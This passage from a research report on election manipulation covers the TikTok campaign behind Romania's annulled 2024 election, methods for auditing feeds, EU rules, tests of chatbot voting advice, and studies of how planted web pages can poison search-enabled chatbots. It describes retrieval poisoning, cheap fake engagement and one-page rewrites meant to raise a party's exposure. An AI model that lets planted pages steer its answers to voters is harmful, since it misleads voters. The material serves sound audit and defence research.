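| TikTok, January 2025 | 27,217 | Posted comments, mostly for AUR |

Adding these figures up could count the same accounts twice. Prosecutors also traced their network of more than 20,000 accounts to Turkey, so it may be the one that TikTok removed. They treat the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence notes as a separate network.

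The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December but annulled the election on 6 December, two days after the authorities had declassified the intelligence notes and while Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off (International IDEA, *Constitutional Court annuls presidential election*, 2024). According to Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025), the Court's reasons included misuse of platform algorithms, election material without the required labels, and undeclared campaign money. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision extreme and deeply concerning in a state governed by the rule of law.

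Election officials refused to register Georgescu for the repeat election, and the Court upheld the refusal. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off on 18 May 2025 with about 54% of the vote against AUR's George Simion.

### Did the accounts decide the result?

There is good evidence that coordinated accounts and hidden payments promoted Georgescu, but no comparable evidence that they put him in first place. Šlerka notes that neither the Court nor the intelligence services analysed how the campaign affected TikTok's ranking or the vote, and that nobody has proved the Russian involvement the services alluded to. VIGINUM also accepts that a candidate's over-exposure online is not enough to explain votes for him.

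The claim holds only if the fake accounts raised Georgescu's exposure and the extra exposure won him enough votes. In the notation used earlier, testing the first condition requires both E(*t*, *x′*), his exposure with the fake accounts, and E(*t*, *x*), his exposure without them. Nobody outside TikTok can calculate the second figure. Genuine supporters were posting on instructions at the same time, and TikTok described them to the Romanian authorities as coordinated volunteers.

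The view counts do not establish how widely voters saw content about Georgescu before the election. The 1.4 billion views reported in DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) run to the end of November, so they include views from after the surprise result made him famous. The same hashtags gained another 1.7 billion views between 6 December and late January, when there was no longer a result to influence. Better evidence comes from a Survation survey of Romanians aged 18 to 35, in which 73% said they had seen content about Georgescu often or very often, whether or not they followed him. This suggests wide exposure among the young, but the survey relies on memory and cannot separate fake promotion from real enthusiasm.

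Young Romanians' distrust of politics is a strong rival explanation for the second step. In a 2024 survey that Šlerka cites, up to 90% of them considered politicians dishonest. A candidate who attacked the whole system could have done well among such voters with much less help.

The attack may still have done harm. The 27,217 accounts amounted to about 0.3% of TikTok's 8.1 million users in Romania, and fake engagement is cheap. Šlerka's colleagues at the Czech outlet Investigace paid less than three euros for 1,000 likes on a cat video, from a site that prosecutors link to the campaign, and the likes arrived within ten minutes. At the listed price, 100,000 likes would cost 236 euros. A test limited to a few hundred fake reactions is therefore a poor guide to attacks on the scale a campaign can afford.

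### How outsiders look into a feed

A researcher can open new accounts, give each one a fixed set of interests and record what the platform shows it. If the accounts differ only in whom they follow, and there are enough of them to average out chance, that choice probably explains most of the difference between their feeds. The method's weakness is that new accounts lack the years of watching and scrolling that shape a real user's feed.

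Donated data shows researchers what real people saw. Volunteers download their viewing history from the platform or install a browser extension that records the posts they see. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and researchers cannot rerun the same week without the fake accounts to see how the volunteers' feeds would have differed.

The platform's own records are the most complete source, but researchers have had trouble getting them. After the Romanian vote, Botan reported in *Algorithmic Influence on Elections* that her team had repeatedly applied for direct access to platform data without success and had used a commercial analytics tool instead. In October 2025, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Slaughter and May.

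EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) describes a study that ApTI, a Romanian digital rights group, ran during the 2025 campaign. ApTI tested Facebook, Instagram and TikTok with four new accounts. Three belonged to supposed adults who followed only the presidential candidates' official accounts. The fourth belonged to a supposed minor who followed educational and gaming content. The researchers reset the phones to factory settings, switched off GPS and Wi-Fi, and never posted, liked or shared anything.

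The adult accounts received political posts from strangers' personal accounts about as often as from the candidates they followed. The amount of political content did not fall during the silence period around the vote, when Romanian law forbids campaigning. In the minor's TikTok feed, 80% of the posts during that period were political.

ApTI concludes that the platforms constantly override users' explicit preferences, but its study design can't support that claim. Following only politicians is a strong signal of interest in politics, and any recommender would respond by showing more political content. The minor's feed is more troubling because nothing about that account suggested such an interest. But it was only one account, and a second one set up identically might have received a different mix. A study with fifty accounts of each type could have shown how much feeds vary by chance.

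Larger studies of TikTok in Romania have tracked accounts rather than feeds. Before the 2025 vote, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* searched weekly for usernames resembling those of candidates and parties, and checked the results by hand. It found 323 impersonators, and about 35% of those it could analyse used Georgescu's name, although he was not on the ballot. It reported 205 accounts to TikTok, which removed 184, so TikTok had missed many accounts that a small organisation could find with the search bar. The study doesn't show how many voters saw the accounts' videos.

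In *The government crisis and manipulation on TikTok*, Voinea, Hassan and Adamescu (2026) analysed 23,599 viral political videos from January to May 2026, when Romania's government collapsed. They also analysed comments, and the followers of 49 accounts that they suspected of coordination. Some of these accounts kept nearly identical posting hours for five months. About half the comments were exact duplicates, and 53.1% of the roughly 268,000 follower records belonged to accounts that had never posted a video.

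Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Many people use TikTok only to watch, so the share of empty accounts means little without the same figure for ordinary accounts. The most repeated text, "Călin Georgescu President", appeared 17,268 times from 9,399 users, which could reflect a bot network or a popular slogan. The matching posting hours are harder to explain as genuine activity. Voinea and colleagues ask whether the fake accounts or the genuine supporters came first, but their data are not enough to tell.

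### Why exposure is not resistance

Suppose a candidate gets 4% of the slots that users see on each of two feeds. An attack with 10,000 fake accounts would raise that share to 5% on one feed and 20% on the other. Without an attack, test accounts would record 4% on both, so they would not show which feed is easier to manipulate. If an audit found a candidate at 20%, the cause could be fake accounts, real popularity or a decision by the platform.

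An audit like ApTI's measures exposure once, with no known attack to compare it against. A direct test of robustness has to supply the attack itself. The platform could do this without touching anybody's real feed:

1. Copy the ranking system, its spam filters and the records of a recent period.
2. Calculate each candidate's share of the places shown to a sample of users.
3. Add simulated fake accounts to the records, for example 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of them, which comment, like and follow on behalf of one candidate.
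4. Let the filters remove what they can, update the model and calculate the shares again.
5. Repeat this for other candidates and other tactics, and publish the largest gain at each number of accounts.

The result would be a lower estimate of *d* for each budget *b*, since the testers cannot try every attack. Replaying old records also leaves out how people would react to the promoted videos. The platform would have to model those reactions or accept that it is measuring only the attack's initial effect on the feed.

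TikTok could run the same calculation in reverse for November 2024. It knows which 27,217 accounts it banned, so it could remove their activity from the records and estimate how often its system would then have recommended Georgescu and AUR. The result would not show how anyone voted, but it would replace much of the speculation about whether those accounts changed what TikTok recommended. No such calculation has been published.

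Outsiders could run a small version of this experiment. The Investigace purchase showed that fake likes are delivered, but not whether they bring viewers. A researcher could post 200 similar videos about cats, buy 1,000 likes for each video in a random half, and compare how many real people each half reached. At Investigace's price, the likes would cost under 300 euros. The experiment would break TikTok's rules on fake engagement, and it should avoid political videos because they could influence an actual campaign.

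### What official stress tests examine

European regulators hold election stress tests, which test organisations rather than ranking systems. ANCOM, Romania's telecoms regulator, ran one in March 2025 with national authorities, platforms and civil society groups. According to a Commission letter quoted in Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), the stress test and an accompanying roundtable helped participants share information and let platforms test how prepared they were.

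Testing how regulators and platforms communicate is worthwhile because a regulator that knows whom to call may shorten delays like the one in 2024, when TikTok found most of the 27,217 accounts only after the election. But a platform could answer every message within minutes and still have a feed that a few thousand accounts can skew. Nothing in the Commission's description suggests that anyone tested a recommender with simulated accounts.

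### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to elections and public debate, at least once a year. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and how fake accounts or automated use could exploit the service. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which may include testing and adapting their recommender systems.

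The law identifies the right adversary, but it doesn't specify how large an attack a platform must withstand or how much effect the attack may have. For example, a platform need not show that 10,000 fake accounts can raise a candidate's exposure by no more than a set percentage. Democracy Reporting International's *Manufactured Support* (2024) points out that the Commission's election guidelines list impersonation, fake engagement and coordinated inauthentic behaviour as risks. This list adds some detail but sets no threshold.

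Platforms must also pay for an independent yearly audit of their compliance. TikTok gave election misinformation its highest priority in its 2023 risk assessment, but its auditor, KPMG, said it lacked the information to form an opinion on the company's risk management. KPMG cited the Commission's open proceedings, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*.

The law also requires large platforms to offer a version of the feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Likes and comments from strangers cannot change this version if it shows only posts from followed accounts in chronological order, but fake likes can still get a video in if it shows whatever is popular in the country.

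### The cases against TikTok and X

The European Commission opened its election case against TikTok on 17 December 2024. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case covers the risk that coordinated or automated accounts manipulate the recommender, and TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

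Almost two years later, the investigation has produced no findings. In Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in October 2026 that it was still running and was also drawing on every European election since then. The wider scope may strengthen the evidence, but it also leaves the case with no obvious end.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Act. The finding concerns the repeated recommendation of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and the damage to users' mental health, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It belongs to a separate investigation that began in February 2024 and does not cover elections. TikTok called the Commission's statements fundamentally inaccurate,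 NDTV Profit reports, and can reply before any final decision.

The remedies could still matter for elections. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the Commission suggested testing the algorithm regularly and giving more weight to users' explicit preferences. A platform that tests its feed for one kind of harm could use many of the same tools to simulate fake accounts.

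In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act for deceptive verification badges, poor advertising transparency and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned how X ranks political posts. Geese (2025), in *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy*, complained that the Commission had expanded its inquiry into X's recommender in January 2025 but still had not reached a decision. In arguing for that inquiry, she claimed that X consistently favours far-right accounts, but the Commission had not made that finding.

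In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is nevertheless asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, as Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports. A separate Commission investigation concerns sexualised images made with Grok, X's chatbot.

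By early December 2026 the Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The other two fines went to the online shops Temu and AliExpress. No platform has yet paid a fine under the Act for failing to protect an election from manipulation of its feed.

### Does the AI Act cover voting advice?

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring robustness. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical threshold. The systems must be protected against data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model.

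Most voting advice applications probably fall outside these rules. The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. L1, L2 and agreement count are such rules. A tool that learns from its users, or chooses questions with a trained model, could qualify as AI. Its operator might argue that it informs voters and is not intended to influence them, but no court has decided whether that defence works for a tool that ranks parties. Smartvote's Swiss service is outside the EU in any case.

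General-purpose chatbots also seem to fall outside the high-risk category, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, not on what users ask. A company that tells its chatbot not to recommend candidates has a good argument that influencing votes is not the intended purpose. A chatbot sold as a voting adviser would be much harder to exclude.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them for this category to 2 December 2027, more than seven months after France is due to elect its next president.

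## How reliable is chatbot voting advice when nobody is attacking it?

The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover general-purpose chatbots, so the makers of these chatbots don't have to prove that the voting advice they give is sound. Regulators, campaigners and academics have tested the advice anyway, without trying to manipulate the chatbots. Their results matter for robustness because anyone looking for an attack has to tell its effects apart from a chatbot's ordinary errors.

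Smartvote returns the same ranking whenever a voter enters the same answers. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice in two chats opened a minute apart. A party's exposure E(*t*, *x*) is then an average over many possible answers, and a researcher can only estimate it from a sample. If a chatbot recommends a party in a share *p* of its answers, and someone collects *n* answers before a suspected attack and *n* after it, chance alone typically makes the two measured shares differ by about

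√( 2 · *p* · (1 − *p*) / *n* )

Researchers usually want a difference at least twice its standard error before they rule out chance. For a party with a 20% share, they could detect only a jump of at least about 36 percentage points if they collected ten answers each time, but a thousand answers each time would let them detect a jump of about 3.6 points. A voter who asks once cannot detect either change.

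Chatbots' answers vary more on some tasks than on others. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reviews evidence that language models answer fairly consistently when a political questionnaire is repeated or reworded, though less so on controversial topics. But in an audit of three chatbots with prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine, up to 53% of the prompts produced answers that differed in accuracy when repeated in new chats. Answers also change over time. During the 2024 US election campaign, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put questions to twelve models nearly every day. Some answers shifted slowly and others changed abruptly, and some of these jumps matched no known update. Anyone comparing a model's answers before and after a given date could easily mistake such a jump for an attack.

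A chatbot's answers can also vary with what it has stored about the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers shifted towards the politics those opinions implied. Tests in a fresh session, like the Hungarian one below, miss this effect.

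### The Dutch tests

The Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat before the parliamentary election of October 2025. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reports that chatbots ranked either Geert Wilders' far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. Four parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even when the input exactly matched the views of one of them.

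Erikson puts the number of parties at 15. With the same number of profiles for each party, a tool that matched every profile to its party would give any two parties a combined 2/15 of the first places, or about 13%. The chatbots gave these two parties more than four times that share.

Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the recommendations were concentrated on one party on the left and one on the right. The chatbots evidently responded to whether a voter leaned left or right but had trouble telling neighbouring parties apart. The press release's claim that the same two parties came up regardless of the user's question is therefore probably overstated. Both parties led the polls, so fame may partly explain why the chatbots favoured them, but it can't be the only reason, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing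 party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

The authority repeated the exercise for the municipal elections of March 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. When a chatbot named a first choice, it chose a local party in 1% of cases, according to ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*. Local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections. Vote share is only a rough benchmark for advice based on policy, but that can hardly explain so large a gap, especially since the chatbots could barely name any specific local parties, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*. The authority suggests this is because training data contain little about local parties.

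The voting tool keus.nl, built on Anthropic's Claude, was also unreliable for local elections. It looked like a voting advice application, but a language model supplied its content. It asked voters in Gouda, an inland town, about managing the dunes, and it could recommend Gouda Bewust, a party that does not exist. According to Joop's *Volgens AI vormen D66 en GL een partij*, people consulted the tool 70,000 times before its maker withdrew it.

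### A missing party in Hungary

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a Berlin-based campaign group known as Liberties, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini three weeks before Hungary's election of April 2026. The Hungarian voting advice application Voksmonitor supplied party positions from its draft questionnaire, and the researchers turned them into five voter profiles, one for each party with a national list. They submitted each profile to each chatbot 20 times, asking ten times for advice on whom to vote for and ten times for a percentage match with each party, which gave 200 answers.

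Voksmonitor had not yet published its tool, so the chatbots could not look up the matching answers. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gives detailed results for two profiles, one copied from the governing party, Fidesz, and one from its main challenger, Tisza. The table covers the request for advice, with ten answers in each column.

| Share of answers | ChatGPT, Tisza profile | ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | Gemini, Tisza profile | Gemini, Fidesz profile |
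|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out the right party | 0% | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Mentioned Tisza at all | 20% | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Included parties not standing | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Ten answers per profile is a small sample, but chance cannot plausibly explain why Gemini got one right for one profile and all ten for the other. The evidence of a difference is weaker for ChatGPT, which got none right for one profile and five for the other. If it were equally accurate on both, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 3% of the time.

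The two chatbots seem to have failed in different ways. ChatGPT rarely mentioned Tisza, and in half of its answers to the Tisza profile it named the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small party with little chance of entering parliament, as the closest match. Gemini usually mentioned Tisza but did not connect it with the party's positions. Outdated knowledge is a likely cause of both failures, because the answers named many parties that were no longer running. A voter who followed ChatGPT's advice could have wasted a vote on DK in an election that Tisza won with a two-thirds majority. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon makes clear that Liberties does not claim the chatbots affected the result.

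The percentage matches were no better, although they looked more exact. ChatGPT never gave Tisza a score. Gemini always gave a score to Momentum, which was not running, but less than half the time to two parties that were. Given the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialists (MSZP) at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. Liberties found no consistent logic behind these figures.

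### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza used real people's opinions, whereas the other two studies used constructed profiles. They took 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview each person's position on three issues (from 1 to 11) and the importance of each issue (from 1 to 5). They uploaded the data in batches of 20 people and told the model to write one party name for each person. They compared its choices with those of the weighted L1 formula described earlier, using experts' ratings of the parties' positions.

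Gemini recommended the same party as the formula to 68% of respondents. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29%, compared with 20% under the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Most of Die Linke's share went to the SPD. When Gemini differed from the formula, it usually chose another party on the same side of politics, much as the chatbots did in the Netherlands, though its totals for the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens were close to the formula's.

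When Atkinson and Saproza ran the whole test again, 85% of respondents got the same party as before. This implies that, on average, the model gives a respondent their most frequent party between 85% and 92% of the time (0.92 is the square root of 0.85). Randomness therefore accounts for 8 to 15 points of the 32-point disagreement with the formula. The other 17 to 24 points come from consistent differences, which would remain even after running the model several times and taking the most common answer.

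About 900 people got a different party in the second run, but the switches cancelled out, so the parties' totals hardly changed. If people switch independently, chance moves a party's share by at most about half a percentage point in a sample this large. An auditor with the same 6,022 profiles could therefore detect an attack that raised a party's share by two percentage points, if the model itself had not changed in the meantime.

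Gemini does better when its advice is compared with how people actually voted. For just over half of them, the party it recommended was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for, while for just over 12% it was further away. People with the least interest in politics gained 43% more than those with the most, and people with the least education gained 32% more than those with the most.

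These people also use voting advice applications least, which is a serious argument for letting chatbots help. But the advice's shortfall against the best available party did not vary significantly with interest or education, so the less interested gained more because their own votes had been further from their stated views. Any reasonably competent adviser would probably produce the same pattern. Real users would also have to put their views into words, which people who rarely think about politics may find harder than filling in a survey scale.

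### Turning the tests into metrics

The studies measured different things, and none covers everything a regulator would want to know. Together, their measurements form a set of metrics applicable to any chatbot.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Profile recovery | How often a profile copied from a party leads to that party | 0% to 100% in Hungary |
| Agreement | Share of voters who get the same party from a reference formula | 68% in Germany |
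| Concentration | Share of first places that go to the two favourite parties | Over 56% in the Netherlands |
| Repeat consistency | Share of voters who get the same party when they ask again | 85% in Germany |
| Wording consistency | Share of voters who get the same party after a rewording | Not measured in Hungary or Germany |
| Policy distance | How much further away the recommended party is than the closest one | Further away for 32% in Germany |
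| Ballot errors | Share of answers that include parties not standing | 90% to 100% in Hungary |

Policy distance shows how far a recommended party is from the voter, whereas agreement only records whether it is the best match. Suppose a voter has positions 4, 9 and 6 on the three issues and importance ratings of 3, 5 and 2. Party A, at (5, 10, 9), has a weighted distance of 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. Party B, at (4, 6, 6), has a distance of 15. A chatbot that recommends B disagrees with the formula, which picks A, but its advice is almost as good. If the voter had chosen a party at a distance of 30, switching to B would still reduce the distance by 15.

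High consistency isn't enough either, since a chatbot that recommended the PVV to everybody would score 100% on both consistency metrics. The problem would show up in the metrics for concentration and policy distance. Wording consistency deserves more attention than it has had, because real voters phrase the same opinions in many different ways. A researcher could measure it easily by writing ten versions of each profile, submitting each version ten times, and checking whether the advice varies more between versions than within them.

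A model's own political leaning is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* found that ChatGPT's answers to a user with no stated politics most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users, whereas Gemini over-recommended the right-wing AfD in another study. The two studies tested different models, so this contrast is only suggestive.

### Is a voting advice application a fair standard?

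Agreement with a reference tool shows that advice is good only if the reference is good. With the same Smartvote voters and candidates, the Swiss People's Party's visibility was 1.4 times as high under Smartvote's oldest formula as under L2. Gemini's figure for the AfD exceeded the reference figure by about the same ratio, 29% against 20%. Atkinson and Saproza mention that Gemini may be applying something closer to a directional rule, which favours parties with firm positions. They also suggest that heavy media coverage may have made the AfD more prominent in the training data, or that the model may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. Recalculating the reference with a directional formula would test the first explanation, and asking Gemini to place each party on the three scales would test the last.

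Established tools also disagree with each other. The 43% agreement between StemWijzer and Kieskompas in 2006 is well below Gemini's 68% agreement with the formula. Gemini has an advantage in this comparison because it and the formula used the same three answers, while the two Dutch tools asked different questions. Still, a chatbot that disagreed with StemWijzer for a third of voters would not necessarily give worse advice.

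This objection is weak when applied to the Hungarian results or the Dutch parties that chatbots failed to recognise. If a voter's answers are identical to a party's, every matching method discussed here ranks that party first or tied for first, so a chatbot that never finds the party is wrong by any of these methods.

Voters may also want an adviser to consider more than policy. A chatbot could point out that a party is unlikely to pass the electoral threshold, or that two parties have ruled out governing together, and then reasonably recommend a party that isn't the closest match. The chatbots departed from policy matching in the Hungarian answers, but few of those answers gave reasons like these.

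### Should chatbots refuse?

In 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, one of the few explicit policies on record. Atkinson and Saproza borrow the term "soft censorship" for the more common approach, in which developers discourage political recommendations without blocking them. This approach prevents few recommendations; in the second Dutch test, the chatbots withheld advice in only 7% of requests. In Hungary, ChatGPT mostly avoided naming a party outright but still described which parties suited the voter. Such an answer still gives parties exposure, so the disclaimer would not protect against an attacker either.

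Blocking questions by topic also misses some questions. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked questions about candidates less reliably than its other election safeguards would suggest. Other models gave no information on candidates or made up stories about them, including scandals.

The Dutch authority wants providers to stop their chatbots from being used for voting advice. Van der Burgt compares such a refusal to refusing help with improvised weapons. Liberties would allow personalised advice that meets high standards of accuracy and consistency, and otherwise have chatbots refer voters to official sites and established voting tools. Erikson argues for keeping the advice available while reducing its risks. The German findings on less interested voters support her, but only for countries and parties that the model has good information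 about. A referral would have served most voters better in Hungary or in a Dutch municipality.

For now, the decision is largely up to the companies. In March 2026, the Dutch interior minister told parliament that no Dutch body has the power to act against AI voting tools that are not reliable, transparent and understandable (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2026). His ministry was talking to chatbot providers instead.

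Newer models may solve part of the problem, since they may know more about small parties, and those that search the web can find out who is standing. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is no longer a leading model, and nobody appears to have repeated these party-matching tests on the strongest models of late 2026. But shortly before the US midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

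Some developers limit the sources a chatbot can use. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched before the 2025 German election, uses party manifestos to answer questions and tells users when a manifesto doesn't address a point. A separate function searches the web to check a party's claims or add context to them. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a more cautious Dutch chatbot that explains difficult terms using only answers written by researchers. This prevents it from inventing parties, but limits it to questions the researchers anticipated.

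## Can people who publish web pages change what chatbots tell voters?

A web page can influence a chatbot's answer only if the chatbot's search retrieves the page and the language model then uses it. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026). The two chances multiply, so if the search retrieves a page for 30% of the voters who ask a question, and the model uses it in half of those cases, the page affects 15% of the answers.

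A planted page can change a chatbot's answers faster than fake accounts can change a feed, because the chatbot can use the page without being trained on it first. Digital Trends describes a BBC test in which a journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a blog post that falsely called him the best hot-dog eater among the world's technology reporters. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating parts of the story, but Claude was not. The test used an easy subject, because other pages were unlikely to contradict the post.

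Minor elections can be almost as thinly covered. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that chatbots seemed to struggle to answer questions about the race for the Denver area's regional transit board. One candidate responded by getting profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race. When so few pages cover a race, one new page can greatly affect chatbots' answers, whether or not it is accurate.

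### Which sites do chatbots cite?

The October 2026 study *VoteGEO-Bench* sorts the sites that chatbots cite by how hard it is for a candidate or party to publish on them. It uses answers that other researchers had collected from four search-enabled models between 2 and 8 February 2026, during Japan's lower-house election. For comparison, it gives the same breakdown for Google results from the 2024 US presidential campaign.

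| Type of site | Chatbot citations, Japan | Google results, US |
|---|---|---|
| Owned or self-published, such as party websites | 24.8% to 44.3% | 5.1% |
| Open platforms, such as Reddit | up to 22.2% | 4.5% |
| Press, including paid coverage | 46.4% to 60.9% | about 51% |
| Independent institutions, such as government agencies | 1.4% to 3.0% | 39.3% |

The columns differ in country, election, questions and tool, so they don't show that chatbots rely on party websites more than Google does. The owned share covers every party's website, so any one party controls only part of it. For single candidates, the US political consultancy GPS Impact reports in Campaigns & Elections' *Five Ways Campaigns Can Win AI Search* that 15–20% of citations on common voter questions went to pages the candidate controlled, and 30% or more after the candidate added content. The firm has an interest in telling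 campaigns that they can influence the answers.

The pages that chatbots cite change quickly. In Japan, the share of cited pages that the chatbots cited on every sampled day ranged from 2.7% for questions about amending the constitution to 8.8% for questions about social insurance. If someone altered a page on a fast-moving subject, the chatbots would often stop citing it within days.

The August 2026 study by Mochizuki and colleagues rates sites by their content-injection barrier, which is how hard it is to publish arbitrary content on that kind of site. The researchers first check whether a site belongs to the party in the question. For every other site, two language models identify the type of publisher from the web address and the domain's registration record, and the researchers settle any disagreement. The type determines the rating.

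| Rating | Sites |
|---|---|
| Primary | Official sites of the party in the question |
| Opponent | Sites of rival parties |
| Low barrier | Social platforms, and sites whose owners can publish what they like |
| Medium barrier | News media and companies with an editorial process |
| High barrier | Universities and governments |

The researchers wrote 33 questions about parties' positions on 11 policy topics. They put each question to three chatbots with web search, for five US and eight Japanese parties and three user profiles. This produced 33 × 13 × 3 × 3 = 3,861 answers, all from May 2026.

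GPT-5 mostly cited the party's own sites, which received 67.2% of its citations in the US and 83.1% in Japan. It cited almost no low-barrier sites, which are the easiest for outsiders to publish on. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly cited medium-barrier sites in the US (59.3%) and the party's own sites in Japan (53.7%). Gemini 2.5 Flash cited low-barrier sites the most, at 12.9% of its citations in the US and 17.2% in Japan. In its Japanese answers, however, those sites supported only 9.8% of the cited text, so their influence was smaller than their share of citations. The user's politics and knowledge made practically no difference to the mix of sources.

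*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found a similar gap between companies using mainly consumer questions. Pages the public can write on received 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, which compiles long reports, but 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent.

### Are ruling parties more exposed?

Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that ruling parties are more open to attack, because chatbots' answers about them draw less on the parties' own sites. The difference is large in the US, where the Republicans were the only ruling party in the study.

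| Share of US citations | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party's own sites, questions about the Republicans | 10.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Party's own sites, questions about the other four parties | 86.8% | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| Medium-barrier sites, questions about the Republicans | 21.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% |

Their explanation is that the web holds far more material about a governing party, so the party's own pages make up a smaller share of it. Google reported about 47 million hits for Japan's Liberal Democratic Party and an average of under 9 million for the other Japanese parties. It also reported over 2 billion for the US Green Party, whose own sites still did well, but this is a weak counterexample because many countries have a Green Party.

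The GPT-5 column can be read another way. In answers about the Republicans, about a third of GPT-5's citations went to the party's own sites or to medium-barrier sites, and it hardly cited low-barrier sites. Most of the rest must therefore have gone to high-barrier sites or to rival parties. A party in power announces its policies on government websites, which rate as high-barrier, so a low share for its own sites need not make the party easier to attack. The evidence for greater exposure is better for Claude and Gemini, which relied heavily on the press. Even for those two, the comparison is between one major party and a group that includes three minor ones, which newspapers cover much less.

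The barrier rating measures the opportunity to manipulate chatbots' answers. Mochizuki and colleagues planted no content and did not look for malicious pages, so their figures don't show how often manipulation succeeds. The rating also puts a national newspaper and a small trade magazine in the same class. Every question named a party, which probably steered searches towards party websites, so a voter who asks whom to vote for may get a different mix of sources.

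### How much does rewriting one page help a party?

*VoteGEO-Bench* tests the generation condition by changing one page and leaving the rest alone. Its measure is the exposure gain:

exposure gain = E(*t*, *x′*) − E(*t*, *x*)

Here *t* is a party, *x* is the set of pages retrieved for a question, and *x′* is the same set with one page rewritten. The US part uses 109 questions about the 2024 presidential candidates, with about nine pages per question, and the Japanese part uses 25 voting-advice questions, with about 63 pages each. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from these stored pages with web search switched off, which gave 2,939 test cases. The main US target was the Democratic Party, and targeting the Republicans produced the same overall pattern. In Japan, the program drew one large, one mid-sized and one small party as targets for each set of pages.

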